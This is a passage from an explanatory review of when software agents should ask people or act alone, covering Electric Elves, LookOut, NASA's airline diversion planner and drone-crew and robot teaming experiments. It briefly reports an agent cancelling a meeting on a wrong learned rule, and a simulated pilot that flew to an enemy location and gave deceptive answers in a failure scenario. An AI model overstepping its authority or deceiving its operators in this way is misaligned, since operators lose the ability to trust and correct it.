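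Some users changed their behaviour to suit the software, coming to meetings a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting. Users also felt they had less privacy with their location on a web page. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), a later article on what went wrong in the project, includes privacy and office social norms among the lessons, neither of which was part of Friday's calculation of costs.

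The full calculation turned out to be unnecessary for the auctions because the costs and the pattern of bids varied little between auctions. The researchers replaced the general program with three lines of code that gave the human leader a chance to choose and then let the agent choose. On records of three past auctions, the short version closed the bidding within hours of the time the full program chose. A fixed rule for asking can therefore work well when the decisions are alike. It failed for meetings because a user at a desk and a user on the road needed different treatment.

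### Doing nothing, asking or acting

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, had already worked out a simpler version of the problem for a Microsoft Research assistant called LookOut. When a user opened an email, LookOut, which had been trained on about 1,000 messages, used the text to estimate the probability that the user would want to check the calendar or schedule an appointment. It then did nothing, asked the user, or drafted the appointment.

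The value of each choice depends on whether the user wants the appointment. Horvitz explains the comparison with graphs, but some invented values on a scale from zero to one make it easier to follow:

| Choice | User wants an appointment | User doesn't want one |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Draft the appointment | 1 | 0 |

If there is a 50% chance that the user wants an appointment, doing nothing is worth 0.6 on average, asking is worth 0.8 and drafting the appointment is worth 0.5, so LookOut should ask. The same calculation for other probabilities shows that it should do nothing below 25%, ask between 25% and 80%, and draft the appointment above 80%. If it couldn't ask, it should do nothing below about 56% and draft the appointment above that.

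The thresholds depend on the user's circumstances. A rushed user loses more when LookOut fails to offer wanted help, so it should act at a lower probability. Unwanted appointment windows and questions are both more of a nuisance to someone absorbed in other work, so the threshold for acting should be higher and the range for asking narrower. If the value of asking falls from 0.8 to 0.6, that range shrinks to between 50% and 60%, and if the value falls below about 0.56, LookOut should never ask.

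Horvitz also found that users wanted more time with longer messages before being offered help, so LookOut waited longer when messages were longer. If the user did not answer a question, LookOut's animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

Scerri and colleagues object that LookOut does not handle late or missing replies. This is a little unfair, since LookOut did stop waiting after a while. It could do so with little harm because nobody was waiting for its answer. Friday's model adds the harm that delay causes other people, which Horvitz's three-way comparison leaves out.

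### A simpler rule for asking

One inequality captures the main trade-off in both models. It is this text's own simplification and appears in neither paper. The agent should ask if:

(h − p)S > c + wd

Here p is the chance that the agent's own decision is right, and h is the chance that the operator's answer is right. S is the loss from an error, c is the loss from an interruption, w is the loss from each second of delay, and d is the expected delay in seconds. If the agent acts alone, the expected loss from errors is (1 − p)S. If it asks, the expected loss from errors is (1 − h)S, and the interruption and delay add c + wd. Asking is worthwhile when it reduces the expected loss from errors by more than c + wd.

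Suppose the operator is right 99% of the time (h = 0.99) and the agent 95% (p = 0.95). To make the losses comparable, we measure them all in minutes of people's time, summed over everyone affected. A question takes two minutes of the operator's concentration (c = 2), and the answer takes ten seconds on average to arrive (d = 10). If six people are waiting, each second of delay uses six seconds of their time, or 0.1 minutes, and if sixty are waiting, it uses one minute.

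| Cost of an error (S) | Cost per second of delay (w) | Gain from asking | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4 | 3 | Ask |
| 100 | 1 | 4 | 12 | Act and report |
| 1,000 | 1 | 40 | 12 | Ask |

From the top row to the middle one, only time pressure increases, and asking is no longer worthwhile. From the middle row to the bottom one, only severity increases, and asking becomes worthwhile again. In general, the decision to ask depends on whether the harm from a possible error outweighs the harm from delay. An urgent decision may therefore still justify a question if an error would be serious enough.

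The same numbers show how confident the agent must be before it acts alone. It should ask unless its chance of being right is at least 96% in the top row, 87% in the middle row, or 97.8% in the bottom row. When the agent acts alone, it should report what it did so the operator can correct a mistake. If the operator can undo the action easily, S is smaller and the agent can act alone more often.

If h is below p, the gain from asking is negative because asking replaces a better decision with a worse one, and the loss grows with the severity of the error. This could happen when the person answering is overloaded or mistaken, which could also be true of the people who answer questions from Waymo's driverless cars.

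Severity and time pressure often rise together. Scerri and colleagues varied the weight their model gave to colleagues' waiting time and counted the situations in which Friday would ask, which rose at first and then fell. Friday acted alone at low weights because its mistakes mattered little, and at very high weights because it could not risk a slow reply, even though its decisions were poor. The simple rule misses the later fall if S and w rise in proportion, because it counts every second of delay equally, whereas Friday's colleagues were more annoyed by the twentieth minute than by the first.

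### Adding a hard deadline

In the simple rule, a late answer costs more but is still useful. With a hard deadline, an answer that arrives too late is worth nothing. Let q be the chance that the answer arrives in time, and assume that the agent makes its own decision if it doesn't. The agent should then ask if:

q(h − p)S > c + wd

If the other figures stay the same, asking the question in the top row of the table is worthwhile only if the chance of an answer in time is above 75%. In the bottom row, where an error is ten times as bad, a chance above 30% is enough. An agent that cannot act alone is worse off because the deadline may pass without a decision, as happened when the first Friday waited indefinitely.

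Postponing a deadline raises q, the chance of a timely answer. In the bottom row, raising q from 30% to 90% would add 24 to the expected gain from asking, so the postponement would be worthwhile if the combined harm from it and any extra waiting were less than 24. But some deadlines cannot move. If q is close to zero, asking takes attention and time with almost no chance of a useful answer, so the team needs a play agreed in advance, like those in NASA's airline diversion planner.

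### What the rule leaves out

The rule depends on probabilities that the agent often estimates poorly. In the top row of the table, if the agent is actually right 97% of the time rather than 95%, the gain from asking falls from 4 to 2 and it should act alone. Overconfidence is the more dangerous mistake. Tambe's Friday was following a wrong learned rule when it cancelled the director's meeting, and an agent that relies on such a rule may also calculate that it has no need to ask.

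Scerri and colleagues tested how much their results depended on their estimates. Small changes to the penalty for rescheduling or the value placed on colleagues' time made little difference near the settings they used. Changes to the value of holding a meeting without the user had much larger effects in parts of its range, but their setting was in a stable part. They also assumed that users' answers were correct, which would mean setting h to 1 in the simple rule.

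More recent work uses a language model to estimate the benefit of asking a question. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an assistant that simulates what it would gain by waiting for an answer before acting, compared with acting now and letting the user correct it. On a test called ADAPT, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, against 44% for a system trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6% better than an assistant that always asked. Estimating well when to ask can therefore improve the result as well as reduce the number of questions, although the assistant still left more than 40% of preferences unmet in this test.

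The rule also ignores the effect of repeated interruptions. It treats every question as equally disruptive, but a tenth question in an hour may get a slower and less careful answer than the first. Scerri and colleagues acknowledge that handing many decisions to one user makes a prompt reply to any of them less likely, but leave this problem to future work.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study a version of the problem in which several agents share one person. In one example, each of a procurement manager's agents handles a different purchase. An agent that lacks a specification can ask the manager, search old orders for the answer, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. It can also withdraw a question if it finds the answer first. The paper proves that no policy that scores each task separately can always be optimal, because one agent's question delays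 the others'. For instance, the question in the top row of the table has a net benefit of 1. If it held up another agent for ten seconds, and each second of delay reduced the team's benefit by 1, the team would lose more than it gained.

Their model also shows that an agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, since it can keep working while the person answers. Wang and colleagues propose a method that calculates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its costs were on average 18% to 31% lower than those of three common rules for when to ask. But they too assume that the agents know the relevant probabilities and that the person always answers correctly.

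The assumption about the person's answers is least safe under time pressure. Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026), in *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, review research on how people decide in a hurry. Hurried people rely more on rules of thumb, often put speed ahead of accuracy, and attend mainly to whatever stands out. Stress makes them consider fewer alternatives and stick more firmly to their first choice, and expecting a deadline can be enough to cause it. They may also rely on decision support when they shouldn't.

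In the rule, h therefore falls as time pressure rises, so time pressure can reduce the gain from asking as well as increase the loss. In the bottom row of the table, asking was clearly better, with a gain of 40 against a loss of 12. If haste lowers the operator's chance of being right from 99% to 96%, the gain drops to 10 and the agent should act alone. Below 95%, the agent is more likely to be right than the operator.

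The size of this effect depends on the person and the job. According to Neerincx and colleagues, experienced people often have rules of thumb that work well under pressure, so an expert's accuracy may hold up where a novice's would not. Their review and two expert workshops give no figure for the drop in accuracy, so designers would have to measure it with their own operators at realistic speeds. Neerincx and colleagues recommend rehearsing routines in realistic scenarios and adjusting the amount of information the agent presents to suit the person's state of attention. Both measures could keep h higher when the agent has to ask in a hurry.

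## NASA's airline diversion planner

NASA researchers built two-way communication into software that recommended where to land when a flight could not continue to its destination. The software was for airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground and share responsibility for them with the captain. It came out of a project on whether one pilot, with help from the ground, could fly an airliner that now needs two. In *Human-Automation Teaming* (2018), Battiste, Lachter and colleagues describe six experiments from the project. As the researchers added automation to the ground station, participants said they distrusted it and were unsure why it made its recommendations. The researchers then tried to make the automation work more like a teammate.

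### Splitting up the crew

In the first experiment, ten crews flew a simulator both side by side and from separate stations. Pilots in the same cockpit can hand over the controls with a nod or a short phrase. When they were separated, they became unsure who was flying, who was entering an altitude, and whether a colleague had already entered it. The second experiment, with 18 crews, added shared charts, video and indicators of who was responsible for each task. Crews talked more when they had the indicators, and shared more of the information their decisions depended on. Software gives no physical cues, so a dispatcher can learn what it is doing only from a display or a voice.

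The third experiment, with 35 pilots, tested how much a helper on the ground needs to know beforehand. Helpers who had already been following a flight did no better than those who received it with only a brief message. Battiste and colleagues concluded that people with good displays can catch up on a situation fairly quickly.

In the fourth experiment, five dispatchers and five pilots used a ground station that monitored a fleet of aircraft, raised alerts and spoke aloud. The alerts made monitoring easier, but the software had no good way to choose when to speak, and it talked over both the operator and the pilot. Dispatchers were eager for more support of this kind, while pilots were wary of interruptions from the ground.

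### Cheyenne or Denver

The planner began as a cockpit aid for serious emergencies such as fires and control failures, in which time and safety outweighed everything else. When used on the ground, it also had to handle bad weather, sick passengers and minor faults, which involve more trade-offs. It scored nearby airports on factors such as risk, fuel, weather, distance and facilities, and ranked them by their combined scores.

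*A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task* (Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, 2017) describes a medical emergency in which the planner ranked Cheyenne first although Denver was closer. The original display showed only the ranking, so a pilot who expected Denver could not find out why it ranked lower. Shively lists the questions a person should be able to ask such a system: why it chose A, what about B, how sure it is of A, and how close B was. A ranked list answers none of these directly, and the pilot cannot use it to tell the planner that an airport has poor emergency medical services.

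The planner's recommendation of Cheyenne was sound because the city had a trauma centre three nautical miles from its airport, while Denver's was further from its airport. A dispatcher who did not know this might have overruled the recommendation, or accepted it without being able to tell whether it was good.

### What the new version added

The new version had 13 plays, each for a particular kind of event, such as a medical emergency. When the operator called a play, the planner ranked the airports using weights the researchers had chosen for that event. A checklist also appeared, with the operator's tasks in white and the automation's in blue. The operator always made the final decision and carried it out.

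A table beside the ranking showed the reasons for it, listing the risk, fuel, arrival time, distance, services and medical care for each airport. The researchers had found that the planner's numerical scores misled pilots, so they replaced them with words and familiar units such as nautical miles, which gave the operator and the planner more of a shared language.

Sliders above the table set the weight of each factor. An operator who cared more about arrival time than medical facilities could move the sliders and ask for a new ranking. The operator could also run "what if" trials, changing a weight to see whether the recommendation changed, and could ask for ratings of airports that the planner had not recommended.

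These features answered "why A?" and "what about B?" fairly well, but the table did not show the planner's confidence level. The dispatcher could also use the sliders only to set priorities, not to enter facts. If the dispatcher learned that Cheyenne's trauma centre had closed for the night, lowering the weight of medical care would have lowered it for every airport. The dispatcher could still choose another airport by hand, but the planner would go on ranking Cheyenne as if the centre were open. The argument from brittleness is a reason to add a channel for entering facts like this one.

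The monitoring software could start an exchange by alerting the operator to bad weather on a route, a closed airport, an aircraft off its path, a fault on board, or a pilot who had not acknowledged a warning. Red alerts needed attention at once, amber ones could wait, and green ones were only advisory. Each alert also indicated whether the operator had to act or someone else was responsible.

### A medical diversion step by step

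The first six steps below follow the procedure Brandt and colleagues describe, using Cheyenne and Denver as the example. The last step is a possible later event that the monitoring software could have handled.

| Step | Who opens the exchange |
|---|---|
| The pilot radios that a passenger is critically ill. | Pilot |
| The dispatcher calls the medical emergency play, and the planner returns a ranking with Cheyenne first. | Dispatcher |
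| The dispatcher checks the table to see why Denver ranks lower. | Dispatcher |
| The dispatcher gives arrival time more weight and asks for a new ranking. | Dispatcher |
| The dispatcher and pilot agree on an airport, and the dispatcher sends the new route to the aircraft. | Dispatcher |
| The pilot asks air traffic control to approve the route. | Pilot |
| A storm moves onto the new route, and the monitoring software raises an alert. | Software |

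The software starts only one of these exchanges, to provide information. It answers the dispatcher's questions, but none of the features Brandt and colleagues describe lets it object. If the dispatcher chose weights that favoured a poor airport, the planner would produce a new ranking. People could therefore make more kinds of move than the software could. The reverse is true of the car navigation system, which proposes routes but cannot be asked questions.

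### The ground-station comparison

To test the teaming features, Brandt and colleagues had four dispatchers and two airline pilots each work two 50-minute scenarios, one with the features and one without. After about three and a half hours of training, each participant followed about 30 aircraft and handled about six diversions per scenario. Both versions of the planner ranked airports, but only the teaming version had the table of factors, the sliders and the electronic checklist. The other version came with a paper checklist.

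All six participants preferred the teaming version, with an average rating of 8.5 on a scale where 9 was the strongest preference for it. They were also more confident that they had chosen suitable airports, with an average rating of 7.8 out of 9, compared with 6.3 without the teaming features. That difference was statistically significant, but the ratings did not measure whether the choices were good, so the added confidence may not have been warranted. Participants also rated the planner's recommendations as more acceptable with the features, but chance could easily explain a difference of that size with so few participants.

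The main objective result was less favourable. In *Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming*, Strybel, Keeler and colleagues (2017) found that participants took an average of 101 seconds to change a flight plan with the teaming features and 64 seconds without them. Participants also looked at the planner's display for about twice as long with the features. Much of the extra time seems to have been spent reading, because they looked at the display longer even when they did not move the sliders. They still rated their workload slightly lower with the features, at 1.7 out of 5 against 2.3, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

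Strybel and colleagues ask whether the extra time led to better diversions, but their measurements don't show whether it did. For a flight half an hour from the nearest airport, a better choice would be worth an extra 37 seconds. The added time could matter much more if a fire were spreading or several other aircraft were waiting for the same dispatcher.

The sliders were useful in at least one event. When a fire broke out in a lavatory, five of the six participants changed the weight given to distance, whereas only one changed any weights in the medical emergency. The agreement over the lavatory fire suggests that the researchers had set that weight wrongly, and the sliders let the operators correct it. Once designers have learned this, they can change the preset weight so that later operators don't need the exchange.

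The comparison tested the features as a package, so it cannot show which ones people valued individually. The electronic checklist was at least as popular as the sliders or the table, though a checklist is not really a dialogue. One participant said that without the teaming features, they had sometimes forgotten to look at the paper list when busy.

The comparison is also weak evidence about who should start an exchange, because events began with an alert or a radio call with or without the teaming features. Participants found the spoken alerts useful, but Brandt, Russell and colleagues report in slides on the same study that people thought there were too many announcements. The voice also still talked over the operator and the pilot. Shively's summary for a NATO group, *Human-Autonomy Teaming in a Flight Following Task* (2017), therefore concludes that the data suggest potential disadvantages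 of teaming as well as advantages.

### The cockpit comparison

The researchers next put the tools on a tablet in the cockpit. Twelve airline pilots each flew six scenarios of 12 to 15 minutes in a Boeing 737 simulator, three with the teaming features and three without. The emergencies ranged from mild to severe. *Tech Activity Update US (NASA) HAT-MAPP* (Shively, 2017), a progress report from the month before, described a plan to compare the features with current operations, in which pilots have no planner. The trial itself was a better test of the dialogue, because pilots still received the planner's ranked list of airports when they flew without the features.

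The pilots preferred the teaming version, and *Analysis of Airline Pilots Subjective Feedback to Human Autonomy Teaming*, by Cover, Reichlen and colleagues, also reports that they favoured the tools. But Battiste and colleagues found no difference in the pilots' ratings of situation awareness, workload or trust, and the pilots took nearly the same time to deal with each emergency with both versions. Twelve pilots are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but these results don't support the claim that the features improve awareness or trust.

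The same paper's abstract is more favourable, reporting that pilots found diversion decisions easier and that the automation reduced their workload. Pilots may sincerely have said this when they compared the two versions directly, even though their ratings after each scenario showed no difference. The ratings are better evidence because they did not ask pilots to judge one version against the other.

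Many pilots hardly used the dialogue, and five of the twelve never moved a slider. Three adjusted the weights in the mild emergency, six in the moderate one and four in the severe one. In the severe emergency, four pilots took the planner's first choice when they had the teaming features, compared with six when they did not. The table may have helped pilots see that the first choice was unsuitable, or it may have led them to reject a good one. The trial did not establish which, because it did not measure the quality of the airports they chose.

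With the teaming features, pilots who spent a larger share of their time looking at the tablet reported less workload. The tablet may have made the work easier, but it is just as likely that less busy pilots had more time to look at it. The training was also short, so pilots with more practice might have used the features more.

### Holding the conversation in advance

To deal with time pressure, the NASA researchers moved most of the dialogue to before the work begins, as with the commuter's rerouting rules. The operator stores the goal, the steps and the division of tasks as a play, and later starts it with a word or a button. The software delays its questions until the pauses between actions.

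Their example is a camera at a baseball game. Before the game, the photographer tells the camera the colour of the players' uniforms and where on the field the pictures will be taken. During the game, the photographer only has to say "play at second" for the camera to focus at the right distance and on the right player. If a scene has too much contrast, the camera can ask whether to sacrifice the shadows or the highlights, but it should ask between shots because there is no time for that discussion during a play.

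Shively describes three kinds of working agreement that settle authority between an operator and a software agent. Under "select", the agent offers several options and the operator picks one. Under "veto", it presents one solution and carries it out unless the operator intervenes. Under "auto", it acts and informs the operator. An airline might choose "auto" for a small detour around a storm and "select" for a medical diversion, where the best airport depends on information the planner may not have.

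A veto saves the operator time, but the automation goes ahead if nobody objects, and a dispatcher busy with another aircraft may not have seen the proposal. Shively also calls working agreements a path to full autonomy, because they keep the structure of a task the same while people do less of it. As a task moves from "select" to "veto" to "auto", the operator goes from choosing an option to only receiving a report.

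The experiments tested plays but not the discussion that is supposed to produce them. The researchers chose the plays and their weights, so the operators called plays they had not helped to make. According to the slides by Brandt and colleagues, participants did not always understand what a play was for. The plays also needed branches for events that unfolded differently, and a more flexible division of tasks. Because the researchers wrote both the plays and the events, the trials could not show how operators would cope with an emergency that no play fitted.

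Shively's progress report also describes a study, then under way, of a message the software would send during a pause. In two of five scenarios, the planner made a poor recommendation for the last of six aircraft, then sent an apology at the start of the next scenario. Half of the 24 participants were to receive an apology that gave the cause of the mistake. The other half would also read that the fault was now fixed and that the planner would do better. Such a promise could restore trust even if the fault remained, so it would help operators judge the planner only if the software had good evidence to support it.

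### A communications manager

Preparing in advance does not settle when software should speak during a flight, so the NASA researchers proposed a communications manager. This program would decide when to speak by tracking the team's goals, the plan's progress and the operator's state. Shively's progress report describes a similar agent that sits between the operator and the automation, checks for risks to the goals of a play, and accounts for time pressure and rules of etiquette.

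Tracking the operator's state is in tension with another of the project's principles. The researchers wanted operators to state their goals explicitly so that the software would rarely need to guess what they were thinking or trying to do. A communications manager that waits until the operator seems free has to make such a guess, and it may hold back a message the operator urgently needs.

Some of the problem can be solved without guessing. The ground station's voice talked over people who were using push-to-talk radios, so software could in principle have detected when someone was transmitting. It could then have held green and amber alerts until the radio was quiet and played red ones immediately. This rule would have addressed the most obvious complaint from two of the experiments, though it would not detect when a dispatcher was deep in thought.

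By May 2017 the project had delivered software requirements and a prototype interface for a reusable teaming agent. Programming was under way, with delivery due that October. *Application of Human-Autonomy Teaming to an Advanced Ground Station* (Ho, Johnson and colleagues, 2017) then presented R-HATS, an agent that the company Human Automation Teaming Solutions had developed for the ground station. When the operator calls a play, R-HATS works out which tasks the play requires and can carry them out itself when this is safe and appropriate. These tasks can include sending a new route to an aircraft, which was the operator's job in the earlier comparison.

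R-HATS is the closest known counterpart to the proposed communications manager, but Ho and colleagues present it as a way to run plays and carry out tasks, which is a different problem from deciding when to interrupt someone. It is unclear whether anyone built the part of the communications manager that makes that decision, or tested it with operators.

### Later planners

Single-pilot airliners are still under discussion. *Pilot Acceptance of Reduced Crew Operations in Commercial Aviation*, a 2026 study, calls pilots' acceptance a critical challenge both for flights with one pilot throughout and for flights with a smaller crew during the cruise. By 2021, Shively's laboratory had also turned to small groups of people who each supervise several aircraft, such as delivery drones and air taxis.

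NASA has continued to develop route planners for this kind of traffic. A 2025 technical paper by Ballin, Wing and colleagues describes the agency's Autonomous Operations Planner, which draws up a flight plan, revises it as conditions change, and coordinates it with other airspace users and service providers. The planner therefore has to communicate with others besides the aircraft's operator.

An earlier air-taxi planner shows the problems that can arise when software starts an exchange before it can support the rest of it. Suzuki and Dao, in *A Flight Replanning Tool for Terminal Area Urban Air Mobility Operations*, describe a 2022 version that started by itself when a landing site closed and offered a fleet manager three new routes. Three air traffic control specialists tried it as fleet managers in 12 half-hour runs. They had to choose a route even though the planner did not draw the routes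 on the map or show the factors behind them, and there was too little time to select one and have it flown. Suzuki and Dao planned to add the map and the factors to the next version, and to start measuring the quality of decisions.

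## Laboratory teams with a synthetic pilot or a questioning robot

NASA's trials compared packages of features, so they could not isolate the effect of who starts an exchange. Two groups of American researchers came closer in the laboratory. At Arizona State University, researchers had software, or a person imitating software, fly a simulated drone with two human crew members, and recorded every message. These experiments mainly concern whether team members give information before anyone asks for it. In Florida, researchers working with or for the US Army Research Laboratory studied how much of a burden answering places on a person, using a simulated robot that asked people questions while they were busy with another task.

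### What the drone crew members need from each other

The crew flies the drone past a series of targets and photographs each one. The members communicate only by text chat, and each has only part of the information the crew needs.

| Member | What they have | What they need from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator | The map, and the speed and altitude limits at each point on the route | Confirmation from the photographer that a photo is good |
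| Pilot | The aircraft's controls | The next point and its limits from the navigator, and the height and speed that suit the camera from the photographer |
| Photographer | The camera, and examples of good photos | The distance at which a target comes within range from the navigator, and a suitable height and speed from the pilot |

At each target, the navigator should tell the pilot where to go and what limits apply, the pilot and photographer should agree on height and speed, and the photographer should then tell both whether the photo is good. Any of these messages can be a push or a pull, and pulling takes longer. Target efficiency, one of the researchers' measures, starts at 1,000 points and falls by one for every second the aircraft spends within range of the target. A bad or missing photo lowers it by another 200. If the photographer has a good photo but doesn't mention it until the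 pilot asks, the aircraft stays near the target longer and the team loses points.

Each mission lasted 40 minutes. In the two earliest experiments, each team flew four missions with 11 to 13 targets and then a harder one with 20.

### When teammates think the pilot is software

The researchers first tested what happens when people only believe they are working with software. The pilot was always a randomly chosen participant, but in some teams the researchers told the navigator and photographer that the pilot was a synthetic agent.

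Teams that believed their human pilot was a synthetic agent handled targets less efficiently and planned ahead less than teams that knew the pilot was human, although they gave more suggestions. They also liked the pilot more and reported a lower workload. No software was involved, so software limitations could not have caused these differences. The navigators and photographers seem to have treated the supposed agent as something to help rather than someone to plan with.

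The experiment is evidence that fluent language alone does not make an agent a good teammate. The supposed agent had a human's command of English, and its teams still did worse at the targets. But the experiment took place in the 2010s, when few people had held a useful conversation with a computer, and people who now use chatbots every day may have different expectations.

### A software pilot

The researchers then used a real software pilot that they had built on ACT-R, a computer model of how people think. They designed it to interpret different phrasings of a message, choose a reply, determine whether it needed to communicate, and keep track of the aircraft. Participants learned how to write to it in training, because it could not interpret everything a person might type.

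Of the thirty teams, ten had the software as pilot, ten had an untrained participant, and ten had an experimenter with long practice in the role. The navigators and photographers were ordinary participants in all three groups.

| Pilot | Overall mission score | Efficiency at targets | Recovery from unexpected events | More common way of sharing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Similar to the untrained pilots' teams | Lowest | Similar to the untrained pilots' teams | Pull |
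| Untrained participant | Similar to the software's teams | Middle | Similar to the software's teams | Push |
| Trained experimenter | Highest | Highest | Highest | Push |

The software did as well as a human beginner on the overall score, which combines the rate of good photographs with missed targets and time spent in warning or alarm states. It was weaker at communication. Teams with the software pilot pushed and pulled information less than all-human teams did, and they relied more on pulling. Across all teams, pushing was more strongly associated with good performance than pulling was.

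The researchers traced this to the software's limited model of the navigator's and photographer's jobs. The software could detect when it lacked something it needed for its own job and ask for it, but it did not detect in time when the other two lacked something.

They also concluded that the pilot's passivity had spread to its teammates through what they call entrainment, in which one member changes how the others communicate over time. The teams with the software pilot came to rely on requests instead of anticipating each other's needs. Entrainment could also help a team. Two ordinary participants formed a much better team with a trained pilot who sent and requested information at the right moments.

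The comparison is good evidence that changing one member changes how the whole team communicates, but weaker evidence that the pilot's failure to volunteer information was the cause. The software also had poorer English than the human pilots, and the training had warned participants of its limits. The trained experimenters were presumably better at flying as well as at communicating. The experiment with the supposed agent suggests that merely believing a teammate is an agent accounts for some of the change. To isolate the effect of initiative, researchers would need two pilots who differed only in whether they volunteered information.

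### A team's rhythm

The researchers also measured how predictable each team's communication was. They divided a mission into minutes and recorded which members sent a message in each. Two minutes match if the same members were active in both. The measure, called determinism, is:

determinism = matches that belong to a repeated run of minutes ÷ all matches

Scores range from near zero, for a team whose matches were scattered, to near 100%, for a team that repeated the same pattern throughout the mission. The researchers give three example teams, which scored 52% with the software pilot, 47% with the trained experimenter and 34% with the untrained participant. They call these patterns rigid, moderately stable and unstable, respectively. In their account, teams do best when they are moderately stable, with a routine they can depart from when something unexpected happens.

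This is plausible, but the percentages don't give designers a target. In the experiment with the supposed agent, an example team that knew its pilot was human scored 46%, which the researchers presented as less predictable than the 77.6% scored by a team that believed its pilot was software. The measure also ignores message content and counts silence as a pattern. In the example team with the software pilot, much of the apparent rigidity came from stretches when nobody wrote anything.

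### When the displays or the pilot failed

A third drone experiment tested how teams recover from failures. Twenty-two teams each flew ten missions in two seven-hour sessions, one or two weeks apart. A hidden experimenter played the pilot by imitating the earlier software (a Wizard of Oz design), so the researchers could make the pilot fail at chosen moments. Every mission after the first included one display failure and one pilot failure.

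The display failures removed information from a team member's screen. For example, when the pilot could no longer see the aircraft's height and speed, the photographer still could and had to pass them on. In the most severe version, the pilot needed help from both colleagues.

The pilot failures were harder to recognise because the synthetic pilot gave no sign of being wrong. Its human teammates had to notice the errors and correct them. Sometimes the pilot kept asking a question that a teammate had already answered. Sometimes it flew on to the next target before the photographer had taken the picture, and a teammate had to send it back. It could also misunderstand a message and adjust the altitude for the wrong target until a teammate gave it the right information again.

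The researchers sorted the teams into three groups by performance and counted the teams' pushes and pulls per minute. The table gives pushes first and pulls second.

| Teams | No failure | Display failure | Pilot failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best (8 teams) | 1.18 / 0.81 | 1.59 / 1.22 | 2.04 / 1.63 |
| Middle (7 teams) | 1.12 / 0.68 | 1.43 / 1.04 | 1.57 / 1.26 |
| Weakest (7 teams) | 0.94 / 0.85 | 1.42 / 1.35 | 1.50 / 1.39 |

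All three groups communicated more when something failed. The best teams asked more questions and volunteered more information when the pilot failed than when a display did, while the weakest teams reacted to both failures in much the same way. The best teams replaced questions with unprompted information only in the missions that combined the most severe display failure with the most severe pilot failure. In other missions they increased both, although the researchers had expected them to make that switch under stress, as good human crews do.

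The total number of chat messages did not differ between the groups, so the best teams were not simply more talkative. But the comparison is partly circular, because the researchers grouped the teams partly by how many failures they overcame, and a team could overcome these failures only by getting the right information to the right person. The figures therefore describe how teams communicated when they recovered, but they don't show that telling a weak team to push more information would make it recover.

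As the missions went on, teams overcame more of the display failures but fewer of the pilot failures. Practice evidently helped people more with a blank screen than with a confused teammate. Teams did worst when they faced a simulated cyber-attack in the final mission. One team overcame all its failures in that mission, including the attack, and every member wrote more during each failure. Another team overcame only the display failure, and its navigator wrote nothing while the pilot was malfunctioning.

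### Volunteering information to a pilot that never does

The experiment with failures suggests that a passive agent does not always lead people to volunteer less information over time. Teams pushed more as they gained experience, although the pilot was imitating the same passive software. Pulling declined only slightly.

Bhatti, Demir and colleagues report clearer evidence for the same point in *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*. Thirty teams flew one normal mission and then four in which equipment or the pilot failed. The pilot, again a hidden experimenter, followed a script and gave information only when asked. The navigators nevertheless pushed more information to this pilot than any other member pushed to anyone, both in normal missions and in those with failures.

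The division of work probably explains this, since the pilot cannot fly the route without the navigator's information. Participants also had a checklist and guidance on writing to the agent. Clear roles and instructions may therefore keep people volunteering information even when they get none in return, though the experiment had no pilot that volunteered information for comparison.

The effect of failures on communication with the pilot is less clear. In their abstract, Bhatti and colleagues report that pushing and trust both rose between the two humans and fell between the humans and the agent. But their detailed results show that navigators pushed more to the pilot during failures, and a similar change among photographers fell just short of statistical significance. A fall in trust would be justified in any case, since in one of the failures the pilot flew to an enemy location and gave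 deceptive answers. The experiment cannot separate the effect of those malfunctions from the effect of the pilot's silence.

### A robot that asks for the human's reasoning

The drone experiments measured whether information reached the person who needed it, but not how much each message burdened the person who had to read and answer it. The Army's robot studies measured that burden in a task where the participant had other work to do.

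In *Transparency and Communication Patterns in Human-Robot Teaming*, a dissertation funded by the Army Research Laboratory, Lakhmani (2019) had participants guard a building while a simulated robot searched it. One screen showed the street outside. When a person, vehicle or intruder appeared, the participant had to press the matching button within six seconds. A second screen showed what the robot was doing and why. In some scenarios, the robot also stopped occasionally to ask about the participant's current reasoning.

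All 40 participants worked with the robot both when it only gave information and when it also asked questions. In a six-minute scenario with 28 events, they correctly identified an average of 26.94 events without the questions and 26.49 with them, and missed 0.84 and 1.15 respectively. Both differences were statistically significant but small. Whether the robot asked questions explained about 6% of the variation in correct identifications and 3% of the variation in misses (omega squared).

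Answering the robot's questions reduced correct identifications only in the half of the scenarios where the robot displayed just its own goal, reasoning and expected outcome. In the other half, it also displayed its guess at the participant's goal and reasoning. Perhaps a question was easier to answer when that guess was already on the screen and the participant only had to check it. That would fit the earlier argument that an agent should state its interpretation so that the operator can correct it. But the statistical evidence for this pattern is borderline (p = 0.05), and the finding needs to be replicated before anyone bases a design on it.

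Participants rated the robot that asked questions as more intelligent (3.91 versus 3.67 out of 5), more likeable and more lifelike. Their trust, workload and awareness of the situation did not differ measurably. People can therefore prefer a robot that asks questions even when the questions make them slightly worse at their own task, and designers who rely on user ratings would miss this drop in performance.

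### Who has the last word

A later Army study, *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming* (Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2022), kept the robot's questions and varied what happened after the answer. The robot judged whether a person near the building was dangerous and whether they were passing by or trying to get in, then asked the participant if it was right. The 32 participants either confirmed the judgement or picked a correction from three options.

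For 15 participants, the exchange ended there, which the researchers call the directive style. For the other 17, the robot then said whether it agreed with the answer, which they call the nondirective style. Each participant worked through one scenario with light traffic, where someone or something new appeared about every ten seconds, and one with heavy traffic, where the interval was five seconds.

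The table compares the two styles. Its last column gives Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Measure | Robot replies | Robot doesn't reply | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
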